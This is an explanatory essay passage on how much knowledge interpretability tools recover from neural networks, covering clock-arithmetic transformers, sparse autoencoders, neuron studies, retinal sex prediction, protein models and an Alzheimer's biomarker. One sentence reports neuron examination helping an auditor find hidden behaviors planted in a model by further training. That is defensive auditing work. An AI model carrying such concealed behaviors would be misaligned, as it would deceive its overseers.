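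Switching off a program's search helps separate its knowledge from its calculation. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and the network alone rated 3,055, below the best humans. Most of the program's lead over people therefore depended on search. But this compares professionals who look ahead with a network that does not. The network may still judge a position at a glance better than any human can, and analysis tools reduce that judgment to a percentage.

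## How much of a language model current interpretability tools recover

Go programs show players the results of a search but almost nothing of what the neural network computes. Interpretability tools are designed to describe this kind of computation. They have come close to doing so for very small networks, but their descriptions of language models still leave out a great deal.

### A small network that researchers worked out

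In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. These had learned from examples to add hours on a 113-hour clock. The researchers found from the weights and activations that the networks turned addition into rotation around a circle.

On this clock, 90 plus 40 is 17. A network gets there in three steps:

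1. It places each number on a circle. Each hour is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19, so 90 is at 286.7 degrees and 40 is at 127.4. The network represents each position by its cosine and sine, which are 0.288 and −0.958 for 90, and −0.608 and 0.794 for 40.
2. It adds the angles without ever handling them directly, using the rule cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Here that gives 0.288 × (−0.608) − (−0.958) × 0.794 = 0.586. A similar rule gives a sine of 0.811. These are the coordinates of the point at 54.2 degrees, which is where 17 sits.
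3. It scores all 113 possible answers by the cosine of their angle from that point. The answer 17 scores 1, the maximum.

One circle isn't enough in practice, because 18 is only 3.19 degrees from 17 and scores 0.998, almost the same as 17's score of 1. The networks therefore use several circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers. On a circle where the spacing is 41 times as large, 18 is 130.6 degrees from 17 and scores −0.651. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for 17 and about 0.35 for 18.

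The networks first memorized their training examples and failed on new sums for a long time, then improved abruptly, a pattern called grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for it in versions saved earlier in training. While scores on new sums stayed low, the circular method had been growing steadily, which the networks' answers did not reveal. The networks later discarded what they had memorized. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

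### Different methods and rival accounts

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes similar networks that do the same sums by averaging the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between the points for 90 and 40 is at an angle of 207.1 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 414.2 degrees, or 54.2 after subtracting a full turn, so the answer is again 17.

The two methods have different weaknesses. Averaging 90 and 40 gives a weak signal on this circle because the numbers are almost opposite each other, which puts their midpoint only 18 percent of the way from the center to the edge. A network that averages therefore has to rely more on its other circles. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used several methods in parallel. Someone who assumed that every such network multiplied would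 predict most answers correctly but be wrong about how some of the networks reached them.

Several explanations can fit the same network. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to test every candidate explanation of a given type. They found that many different parts of a network could each reproduce its behavior perfectly, and that many different interpretations fit the same part.

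This is only a limited problem for knowledge extraction, because a person who wants to learn clock addition can use any account that gives the right sums. Rival accounts become a problem when they agree on every case researchers tested but disagree on an untested one. That can't happen with a logic function of two inputs, since researchers can test every case, but they can't test every input to a language model.

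### Why researchers turned from neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its two main types of layer are attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. A language model's "neurons" are usually the units inside its MLP layers.

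Many neurons in a language model respond to things that appear unrelated. The AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding." The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, researchers have to separate these combinations before they can read the concepts.

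A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features taken from a very long list. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, gives formulas for a close relative, the transcoder, that work in the same way. Each feature first reads the activations x and gets a strength:

aᵢ = max(0, x · eᵢ + cᵢ)

The tool then rebuilds the activations from the features:

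x̂ = b + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the direction that feature i detects, uᵢ is the direction it writes, and cᵢ and b are fixed adjustments. Suppose a model has two activations, 3 and 4.1, and one feature detects and writes the direction (0.6, 0.8), with c = −0.08. Its strength is 1.8 + 3.28 − 0.08 = 5. If b is zero and every other feature has a strength of zero, the rebuilt activations are 3 and 4. One feature has replaced two activations, with an error of 0.1 in the second.

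The autoencoder learns to keep such errors small while using few features at a time. In the transcoders that nuppal trained on the attention layers of GPT-2, about 10 to 20 features are typically active for each token. Finally, a person or another AI system reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature.

### From features to a diagram

A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from a question to an answer. In 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing this as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. One example asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method works roughly as follows:

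1. Train a transcoder, which predicts what the MLP layers will output from what they receive. The one for this model had 30 million features.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer, and draw a line for each contribution. The calculation holds attention fixed at whatever pattern it had on this prompt.
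4. Add "error nodes" for everything that the transcoder failed to reproduce.
5. Remove the weakest nodes and lines, then group and name the features that remain.

In the finished graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin." The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento." This is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step toward the answer.

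Anthropic's researchers estimated that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a graph took a person a few hours, even when the prompt was only tens of words long. They also said the method captured only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short, simple prompts.

Error nodes and fixed attention account for some of what was missing. Error nodes have no explanation attached, so a graph that runs mainly through them explains little. Because attention is held fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why attention linked the two. If the answer to a multiple-choice question depends on attention finding the correct option, the graph leaves out how it was found, which is the step a reader most wants to see. nuppal is trying to fill this gap with transcoders that rebuild the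 attention patterns, though so far only in GPT-2, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

### Scoring a reconstruction

The usual test of such a tool's faithfulness is to put its reconstruction back into the model. Researchers replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones, let the model continue, and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text. They often compare the result with what happens when they delete the activations altogether:

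score = (loss after deletion − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss after deletion − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2 bits per token, and it rises to 6 bits when researchers delete a layer's output and to 2.4 bits when they replace that output with the reconstruction. The score is then (6 − 2.4) ÷ (6 − 2), or 90 percent.

The score overstates the quality of the reconstruction. Raising the loss from 2 bits to 2.4 lowers the typical probability the model gives the right token from 25 percent to 19 percent. The score also depends on how much deleting the layer raises the loss. If deletion had raised it to 12 bits, the same reconstruction would have scored 96 percent.

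OpenAI used a more informative measure in 2024, after training an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced GPT-4's original activations, the model's loss matched what OpenAI would expect from a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder therefore missed most of what GPT-4 gained from the additional computing power.

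### What autoencoders lose, and what they find in noise

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether such losses matter in practice. In results published in March 2025, the team trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A classifier that used the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on types of request absent from its training data. Classifiers limited to about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar types of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

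This could have happened because 20 features were too few, so the team also trained a classifier on the autoencoder's full reconstruction. That classifier also did worse on unfamiliar requests. The autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent that was in the model's activations. Further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap, and the team decided to lower the priority of research on sparse autoencoders.

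Autoencoders can produce convincing features even when a model has learned nothing. In 2025, researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automated ratings of how well short descriptions fit the features were about as high as for trained models.

Part of this can be explained by the structure of text itself, which a random network can preserve. A feature that responds to the word "Dallas" is easy to find in any network that receives the word, whether or not the network has learned that Dallas is in Texas. Some features of trained models clearly came from learned computation, but the usual average scores could not distinguish learned computation from structure already in the text. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has recovered knowledge. Experiments that test the predicted effect of changing a feature, like the one with Texas and California,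 provide much stronger evidence.

### The return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. In his October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He estimated that another 7 percent or so have two related jobs and that 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped argue that neurons mix unrelated jobs.

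Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs developed those jobs in small steps. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy." It came to detect "diy," and then "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Someone who saw only the finished neuron might not see how these jobs are related.

Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's study that year of a very small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

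But these numbers don't measure how much of the earlier failure was due to the tools, because the models and the definition of success also changed. Cammarata's results for InceptionV1, the image network that Olah had studied, illustrate the problem. Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The new network's being easier to interpret is little evidence of whether researchers had interpreted the old one poorly.

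Cases where people re-examine the same neuron are more useful. Researchers treated an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cats and cars as a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a unit. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. If that is right, experts missed a short and faithful account of the neuron for years.

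In a similar example from a language model, one neuron in Cammarata's essay responds to the Titanic and seemed to have other functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat." The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding words.

### What a neuron contributes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, studies this kind of mistake more systematically. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model toward saying "John", but an automated description of what activates it did not mention John.

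Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a technique that identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its layers, to read what individual neurons contribute. In about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. There is therefore usually one thing to describe on any given occasion, though the same neuron could contribute an unrelated concept in another passage.

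Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a modified version of the J-lens more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they caution that this is an early result. When a new tool finds steps that the old one missed in the same model, the old tool's limitations were at least part of the reason those steps had not been found.

Goodfire's technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents experimented on neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote the descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues gave to another AI model, the judge. The descriptions then had to pass several tests:

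- The judge used them to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy.
- Researchers switched off a neuron and substituted activations that the judge had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- The descriptions made it possible to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

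The first test is fairly easy because random text rarely has anything to do with a given neuron. The description "American states" would do well on it even for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. The other two tests are harder to pass by luck. The repair score measures how faithful a verbal description is, and 27 percent of the repairable damage remains unexplained even where the neuron is most active.

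Weak activations are less well understood than strong ones. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off, for each token, the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they tested raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They take this as evidence that the model's performance depends mostly on the strong activations, which are the ones they can describe.

### Objections to the clean picture

Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America. Neel Nanda, who led the clock-arithmetic study and now works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models.

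Ninety percent of neurons can have a clear job even if people understand less than 0.01 percent of the workings, because Cammarata's 90 percent is about naming individual parts and Hilton's 0.01 percent is about understanding what the whole does with them. The same gap existed for networks that do clock arithmetic until Yip and colleagues explained what the middle layer did. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent also depends on judgments about how many weak activations to count and what to regard as a single thing.

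The neuron studies don't necessarily rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Linda Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that overlapping concepts would cause too much interference if they were everywhere, but that the residual stream, the running total that connects the neurons, needs compression much more. On this view, the neurons may be readable while concepts still overlap in the residual stream.

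Another objection concerns which text researchers test on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability was originally supposed to explain and anticipate a model's unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text might fail in those situations, and average scores would barely change. Autoencoder features had also shown this weakness in DeepMind's classifiers, where they did well until the requests became unfamiliar.

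In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. Choosing units that people can read still seems to lose some information, though using neurons doesn't require a second network, which might introduce features of its own.

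### Which failures were the tools'

Some failures are clearly failures of the tools. DeepMind's autoencoder discarded information that a simple classifier could find in the model's activations. The description of the "John" neuron left out the one word needed to understand it. In both cases, somebody found a better account of the same activations or neuron, and it was short enough to use. The high scores for random networks were instead a failure of the tests, which could not distinguish good accounts from empty ones.

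Anthropic's graphs gave no satisfying insight for three-quarters of prompts, and in these cases it is harder to tell whether the limit was the tool or human comprehension. The graphs were bound to be incomplete because they contained error nodes and treated attention as fixed, so the tool certainly accounts for part of what was missing. But nobody has shown that a complete graph would have been short enough to follow. The model might answer some questions through thousands of small contributions that have no simpler description.

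Trying other tools on the prompts where the graphs failed could help show whether transparency or comprehension was the limit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace a model's computation through its neurons instead of through learned features. They found that descriptions based on neurons could use as few active parts as those based on sparse autoencoders. If people could understand the failed prompts from neuron diagrams, the earlier failures would count as transparency limits. If the diagrams were accurate but still unreadable, comprehension would become the likelier explanation.

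### Someone still has to read the map

A perfect set of labels for a language model would be very long. Reading the names of the 30 million features in Anthropic's transcoder, at ten seconds each, would take about nine and a half years without a break. Neurons are fewer, with 442,368 in Qwen3-8B, a small model. At 238 words a minute, a person could read a 20-word description of each in about 620 hours, or 77 working days. These descriptions would still not explain how the neurons work together.

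Such catalogs already exist. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how the model answered "Who are you?" when researchers strengthened or reversed each of those 442,368 neurons. In one reply, the model said it was a smallpox virus. An AI model labeled all 884,736 replies, and no human has checked the labels.

Most neurons do little on any one token, which should reduce the amount to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how far this helps. The study used 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9 percent rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues had reported. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest had 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Three other families showed smaller increases:

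| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Looking through 286,000 neurons for a single token would take 79 hours, even at one second per neuron. This is the best evidence here for a comprehension limit, since it suggests that the faithful account gets longer as models improve, even when every part has a clear label. But these are the neurons needed to preserve the model's predictions in general, and a reader with a specific question may need far fewer. The count also includes each neuron separately, although thousands might do closely related work that one sentence could describe.

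Grouping neurons seems promising for facts. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A person might therefore be able to read such a group as one thing, as a chess master reads several pieces as one pattern. In Shone and Dunlap's second study, examining neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors that further training had added to a model. The auditor could compare the neurons before and after that training and concentrate on the differences.

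People knew about Colorado, the Titanic and "John" before they looked inside a model. The neurons that are easiest to label are the least likely to teach people anything new. It is still unclear whether the 2 to 4 percent of neurons that Cammarata's team has not yet understood include machine-only concepts. These neurons may instead have ordinary functions that current tools describe badly, as they did with the "John" neuron until somebody looked at its output.

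## Signs of sex and disease found by medical and genomic models

Medical and biological models are promising places to look for knowledge that experts lack. For example, eye doctors did not know that a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows whether a patient is male or female until a neural network learned to predict it. Researchers can check what they extract from these models against new patients, photographs and proteins.

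### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks at Google on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. On new patients, the network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen man's photograph as more male than a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

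To find out what the network was using, Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps of the image areas that mattered to each prediction. Three ophthalmologists, who did not know what the heatmaps were meant to explain, examined 100 from predictions of sex. They agreed that 78 percent highlighted the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and that 71 percent highlighted blood vessels. The heatmaps did not identify which features of these areas indicated sex. They also came from a smaller and weaker network, so they may not show what the network that scored 0.97 was using.

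*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports that other ophthalmologists' guesses ranged from the shape of the blood vessels to traces of mascara. One guess was genetic. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off, which might leave a patchy pattern in the retina that men lack. Dieck and colleagues trained their own network, which classified 82.9 percent of photographs correctly. They then gave it 36 photographs of people with Turner syndrome, who are female but have only one X chromosome. If the network had relied on the patchy pattern, it should have classified them as male. It classified 33 as female, so the researchers rejected the idea.

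### Fourteen hypotheses, five confirmed

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used interpretability tools only as a source of hypotheses, which they then tested on photographs the network had never seen. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs. It scored an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another, far below Google's network, which had about 540 times as many training images.
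2. They made heatmaps, and also altered photographs to make them look more male or more female to the network. The "more male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures, the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses, such as that men have larger optic discs.
3. They measured the relevant parts of the eye in 100 new photographs and kept nine hypotheses.
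4. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, with a correction for the number of tests, since anyone who tests enough ideas will find some that succeed by luck.

Five differences survived:

| What differs | Men compared with women | Correct answers on male–female pairs from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the network of blood vessels | 5 percent more | 58 percent |
| Branches of blood vessels | 5 percent more | 58 percent |
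| Brightness of the ring around the optic disc | 2 percent darker | 57 percent |
| Total length of the branches | 2 percent longer | 56 percent |
| Vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 2 percent more | 55 percent |

The last column is calculated from the published effect sizes, assuming the measurements have bell-shaped distributions. Each difference is real, but an observer can infer little from any one of them alone.

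In the first 100 photographs, men's optic discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations, but in the next 400 the difference was only 0.12 and could have been due to chance. Three other hypotheses also failed on the 400 photographs. The differences that were confirmed were smaller than in the first 100, as tends to happen when researchers pick the most striking results from a small sample. The gap in the number of branches, for example, fell from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27. If the researchers had stopped after 100 photographs, they would have taught doctors four signs that may not exist and exaggerated the other five.

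### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Everyone saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. Both groups got about 52 percent right, which was no better than guessing. They then spent about 15 minutes watching a presentation on the differences and practicing on 50 pairs with feedback. On a final test of 100 pairs without feedback, both groups got 66 percent right.

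AUC measures how often a model would pick the man's eye from a pair, so people's 66 percent is comparable to their teacher network's 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network. But similar scores don't show that people and the network use the same signs. Every group that practiced with feedback also saw the presentation, so some of the improvement may have come from signs people noticed for themselves during practice.

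The ophthalmologists did no better than the beginners, whereas strong Go players seem to have learned more from AI programs than weaker players did. Delavari and colleagues compare this result to an older study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job that was thought to take years to master. After researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices did as well as professionals. Understanding a few sentences about blood vessels and a dark ring also takes almost no medical background. The difficulty had been finding these signs, so transparency was the limit for this part of the network's knowledge.

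An earlier attempt at teaching had been less successful. Dieck and colleagues covered parts of photographs with gray squares to see which parts affected their network's answers, which led them to the angle between two veins near the optic disc. They built an online quiz with a tutorial on such features and 50 practice images. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54 percent on the test, though the best scored around 70 percent. The quiz showed one photograph at a time, which is harder than comparing two. A standard formula for such tests equates 66 percent on pairs with about 61 percent on single photographs.

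### The accuracy that nobody has explained

Trained observers beat guessing by 16 percentage points and Google's network beat it by 47, so people have learned signs worth about a third of the network's advantage. In VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), Ipek Oruç, who led the research with Delavari, says the shortfall means there are more differences to discover, which would make it a transparency limit. Dieck and colleagues suggested that the remaining features might be unknown or "even unconceivable to us." If people can't conceive of them, the shortfall would be a comprehension limit.

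Some of the shortfall may come from the limits of eyesight, since people cannot easily see that one eye has 351 vessel branches and another 335. Software can measure such details exactly. A Japanese group led by Yamashita used a formula to combine features that doctors already knew how to measure, such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the color around it. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, the formula scored an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. If these scores are comparable, better measurement could account for 12 points of the 31-point gap between trained people and Google's network. The other 19 are still unexplained. These figures are rough because each study used different photographs. Delavari and colleagues also point out that Yamashita's group tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number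 of tests.

The network's 0.97 may also be too high a target. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), Munk, Kurmann and colleagues trained networks on 135,667 images from a varied group of hospital patients and reached only 0.80. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports that another network scored 0.93 on photographs from the collection it had trained on, but its accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 percent on photographs from an eye hospital. Some of what a network learns may apply only to one set of cameras or patients.

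In the hospital photographs, the network identified sex correctly in 85.4 percent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 percent of eyes with disease in the fovea, the spot responsible for the sharpest vision. This suggests that the fovea carries some of the information about sex, yet none of the five confirmed differences involves it. The fovea is therefore an obvious place for researchers to look next, and it is too early to conclude that the remaining information is beyond human understanding.

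### Missing entries in a protein database

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in natural chains. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2, and obtained 10,240 features from the 320 activations in each layer. They compared the features with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database.

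In the best layer, 2,548 features clearly matched a known label. When Simon and Zou scrambled ESM-2's weights and repeated the process, none did, although hundreds of features still matched individual amino acids. The comparison with biological labels thus distinguished the trained model from a random one, which ratings of autoencoder features had failed to do for language models. However, Simon and Zou cite evidence that such models mostly store patterns that evolution has preserved rather than learning the physics of proteins, so ESM-2 may have learned less than the matches suggest.

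The most useful features were ones that seemed to activate in error. One feature responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found that another database, InterPro, did list a Nudix pattern for the remaining protein, so Swiss-Prot was probably missing a label. They found a similar omission with a feature that activated on about 80 amino acids of a protein section called peptidase S1.

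The extracted claim, that this protein contains a Nudix box, fits on one line. It corrected one database, but biologists already knew the pattern and another database had already recorded it. Asking how much of ESM-2's accuracy the claim retains makes little sense, because it is a single fact and could not replace the model. However, the method can produce many such facts. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) automated the search and found at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a classification of protein structures.

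Another feature responds to certain bacterial enzymes. In one of them, the amino acids it responds to are next to known binding sites for a sugar-carrying molecule and for magnesium. Simon and Zou proposed binding sites at the matching positions in related enzymes where none are labeled, but they say that confirming them will take further work.

Simon and Zou also tested whether features affect the model's predictions. In collagen-like proteins, the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position, and three features respond to this pattern. The researchers gave ESM-2 a short chain with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. Strengthening the three features at the visible glycine made the model more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. Strengthening features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were strengthened. This is good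 evidence that the three features represent the repeating pattern and not just the amino acid.

Fewer than 20 percent of the features from all layers combined match a Swiss-Prot label. The rest may include new biology, known biology that the database leaves out, or nothing useful. Claude wrote descriptions for a sample of 1,200 features and used them to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each one. The median correlation between the predictions and the real activations was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) suggests that some features that help with predictions but have no known function reflect undiscovered biological mechanisms. People have the most to learn from these features, which are also the hardest to check because no database contains the answer.

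### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many from dying cells. Some of the DNA carries methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* introduced Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on both the DNA and its tags. The largest version has 7 billion weights. Prima Mente added a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease and trained it on blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

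Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to trace most of the Pleiades classifier's performance to nine features, all of which closely followed the length of the DNA fragments. Researchers had expected Pleiades to rely mainly on methyl tags, which earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's.

The length of a DNA fragment can carry biological information because DNA in cells is wound around protein spools. Each spool holds 147 letters of DNA, and the piece linking it to the next spool brings the total to 167, a typical length for a fragment in blood. Unusually short fragments could be a sign that something has disturbed this packing.

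The researchers next tried to detect Alzheimer's from fragment length without using Pleiades. They took seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. Of these 2,478 measures, they kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the patients. They combined the 11 in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measures into a probability. They built similar regressions from other signals and tested them all on 25 people from a separate study.

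| What the formula used | AUC | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methyl tags | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Pleiades itself scored about 0.82, according to the newsletter Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146*. If the scores are comparable, the 11-term formula keeps 0.28 of the model's 0.32 advantage over guessing, or almost 90 percent. But 25 people are too few to be sure, and the confidence interval runs from keeping 19 percent of the advantage to scoring well above Pleiades. The intervals for fragment length and methyl tags also overlap, so length may not be the better signal.

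Even so, the formula is a short summary of what a model with 7 billion weights was doing. People in the apartment experiments struggled to predict the output of a formula with eight terms, but a doctor doesn't need to work this one out in their head. A laboratory could measure the fragments and do the sum on a calculator, without Pleiades.

Goodfire warns that the fragment lengths used by the formula could reflect the disease or some accident of how researchers collected the data. For example, if clinics had stored patients' blood for longer than healthy people's, and storage broke up the DNA, short fragments would identify the patients even if Alzheimer's had no effect on fragment length. The new group of 25 came from a different study, which makes such an accident less likely but doesn't rule it out. The formula did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease, scoring 0.51.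 The signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, or the formula may not transfer well to other sets of samples.

Goodfire says in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* that the markers are undergoing experimental validation. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades is part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. Good results for the whole model would not by themselves confirm the claim about fragment length.

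### A ladder of checks

Researchers can check an extracted claim in four ways, which form a ladder:

1. **Prediction:** the claim predicts the model's outputs on new inputs.
2. **Intervention:** changing the feature inside the model changes the output as the claim says it should.
3. **Fresh data:** the claim holds in new data without the model.
4. **Mechanism:** a laboratory experiment confirms why the claim is true.

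Researchers can use prediction and intervention to check whether an account describes the model accurately, and use new data and laboratory experiments to check whether it is also true of the world.

| Claim | Prediction | Intervention | Fresh data | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network tells sex from a pattern left by switched-off X chromosomes | Failed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
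| Men's retinas have more vessel branches and a darker ring | Not tested | Not tested | Passed, on 400 photographs | Not tested |
| Three ESM-2 features represent glycine at every third position | Passed | Passed | Pattern already known | Pattern already known |
| Two proteins have missing labels | Feature responds as expected | Not tested | Passed, in another database | Not tested |
| Certain bacterial enzymes have unlabeled binding sites | Feature responds as expected | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
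| Fragment lengths indicate Alzheimer's | Indirect evidence | Estimated | Tentative, in 25 people | Under way |

Researchers can show that a difference between groups is real without showing that a network uses it. Delavari and colleagues showed that men's and women's retinas differ in five ways, but not that their network's answers depend on those differences. Yamashita's group found differences without looking inside any network. Whether the network uses a difference matters little to someone who wants to learn about eyes, because a true claim is useful either way, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the network is safe to rely on.

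The reverse also happens. The glycine features passed both tests of faithfulness, but they taught biologists nothing about collagen that they didn't already know.

Testing patterns on fresh data is probably the most important step in extracting knowledge. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) warn in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* that machine learning tends to fit its data too closely, so a pattern found in one group of patients may not hold in others.

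### Using a claim without understanding it

Researchers can reject a false explanation even when nobody knows the true one. Dieck and colleagues needed only 36 photographs to reject the idea about X chromosomes, though they still couldn't say how their network did so well. Delavari and colleagues dropped the idea of a larger optic disc after measuring more eyes, without needing to understand the network any better.

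People can also use a true claim before anyone can explain it. The trained observers could recognize more of the men's eyes without knowing why men have more vessel branches. Doctors could use DNA fragment length in the same way if larger studies confirm its link with Alzheimer's.

Relying on a plausible mechanism can be more dangerous than having no explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects examples that critics of explainability have used. Doctors gave drugs for irregular heartbeats to people who had had heart attacks, expecting to prevent deaths, but the drugs caused more deaths. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer because they thought this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. In both cases, doctors found the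 error only from results in patients.

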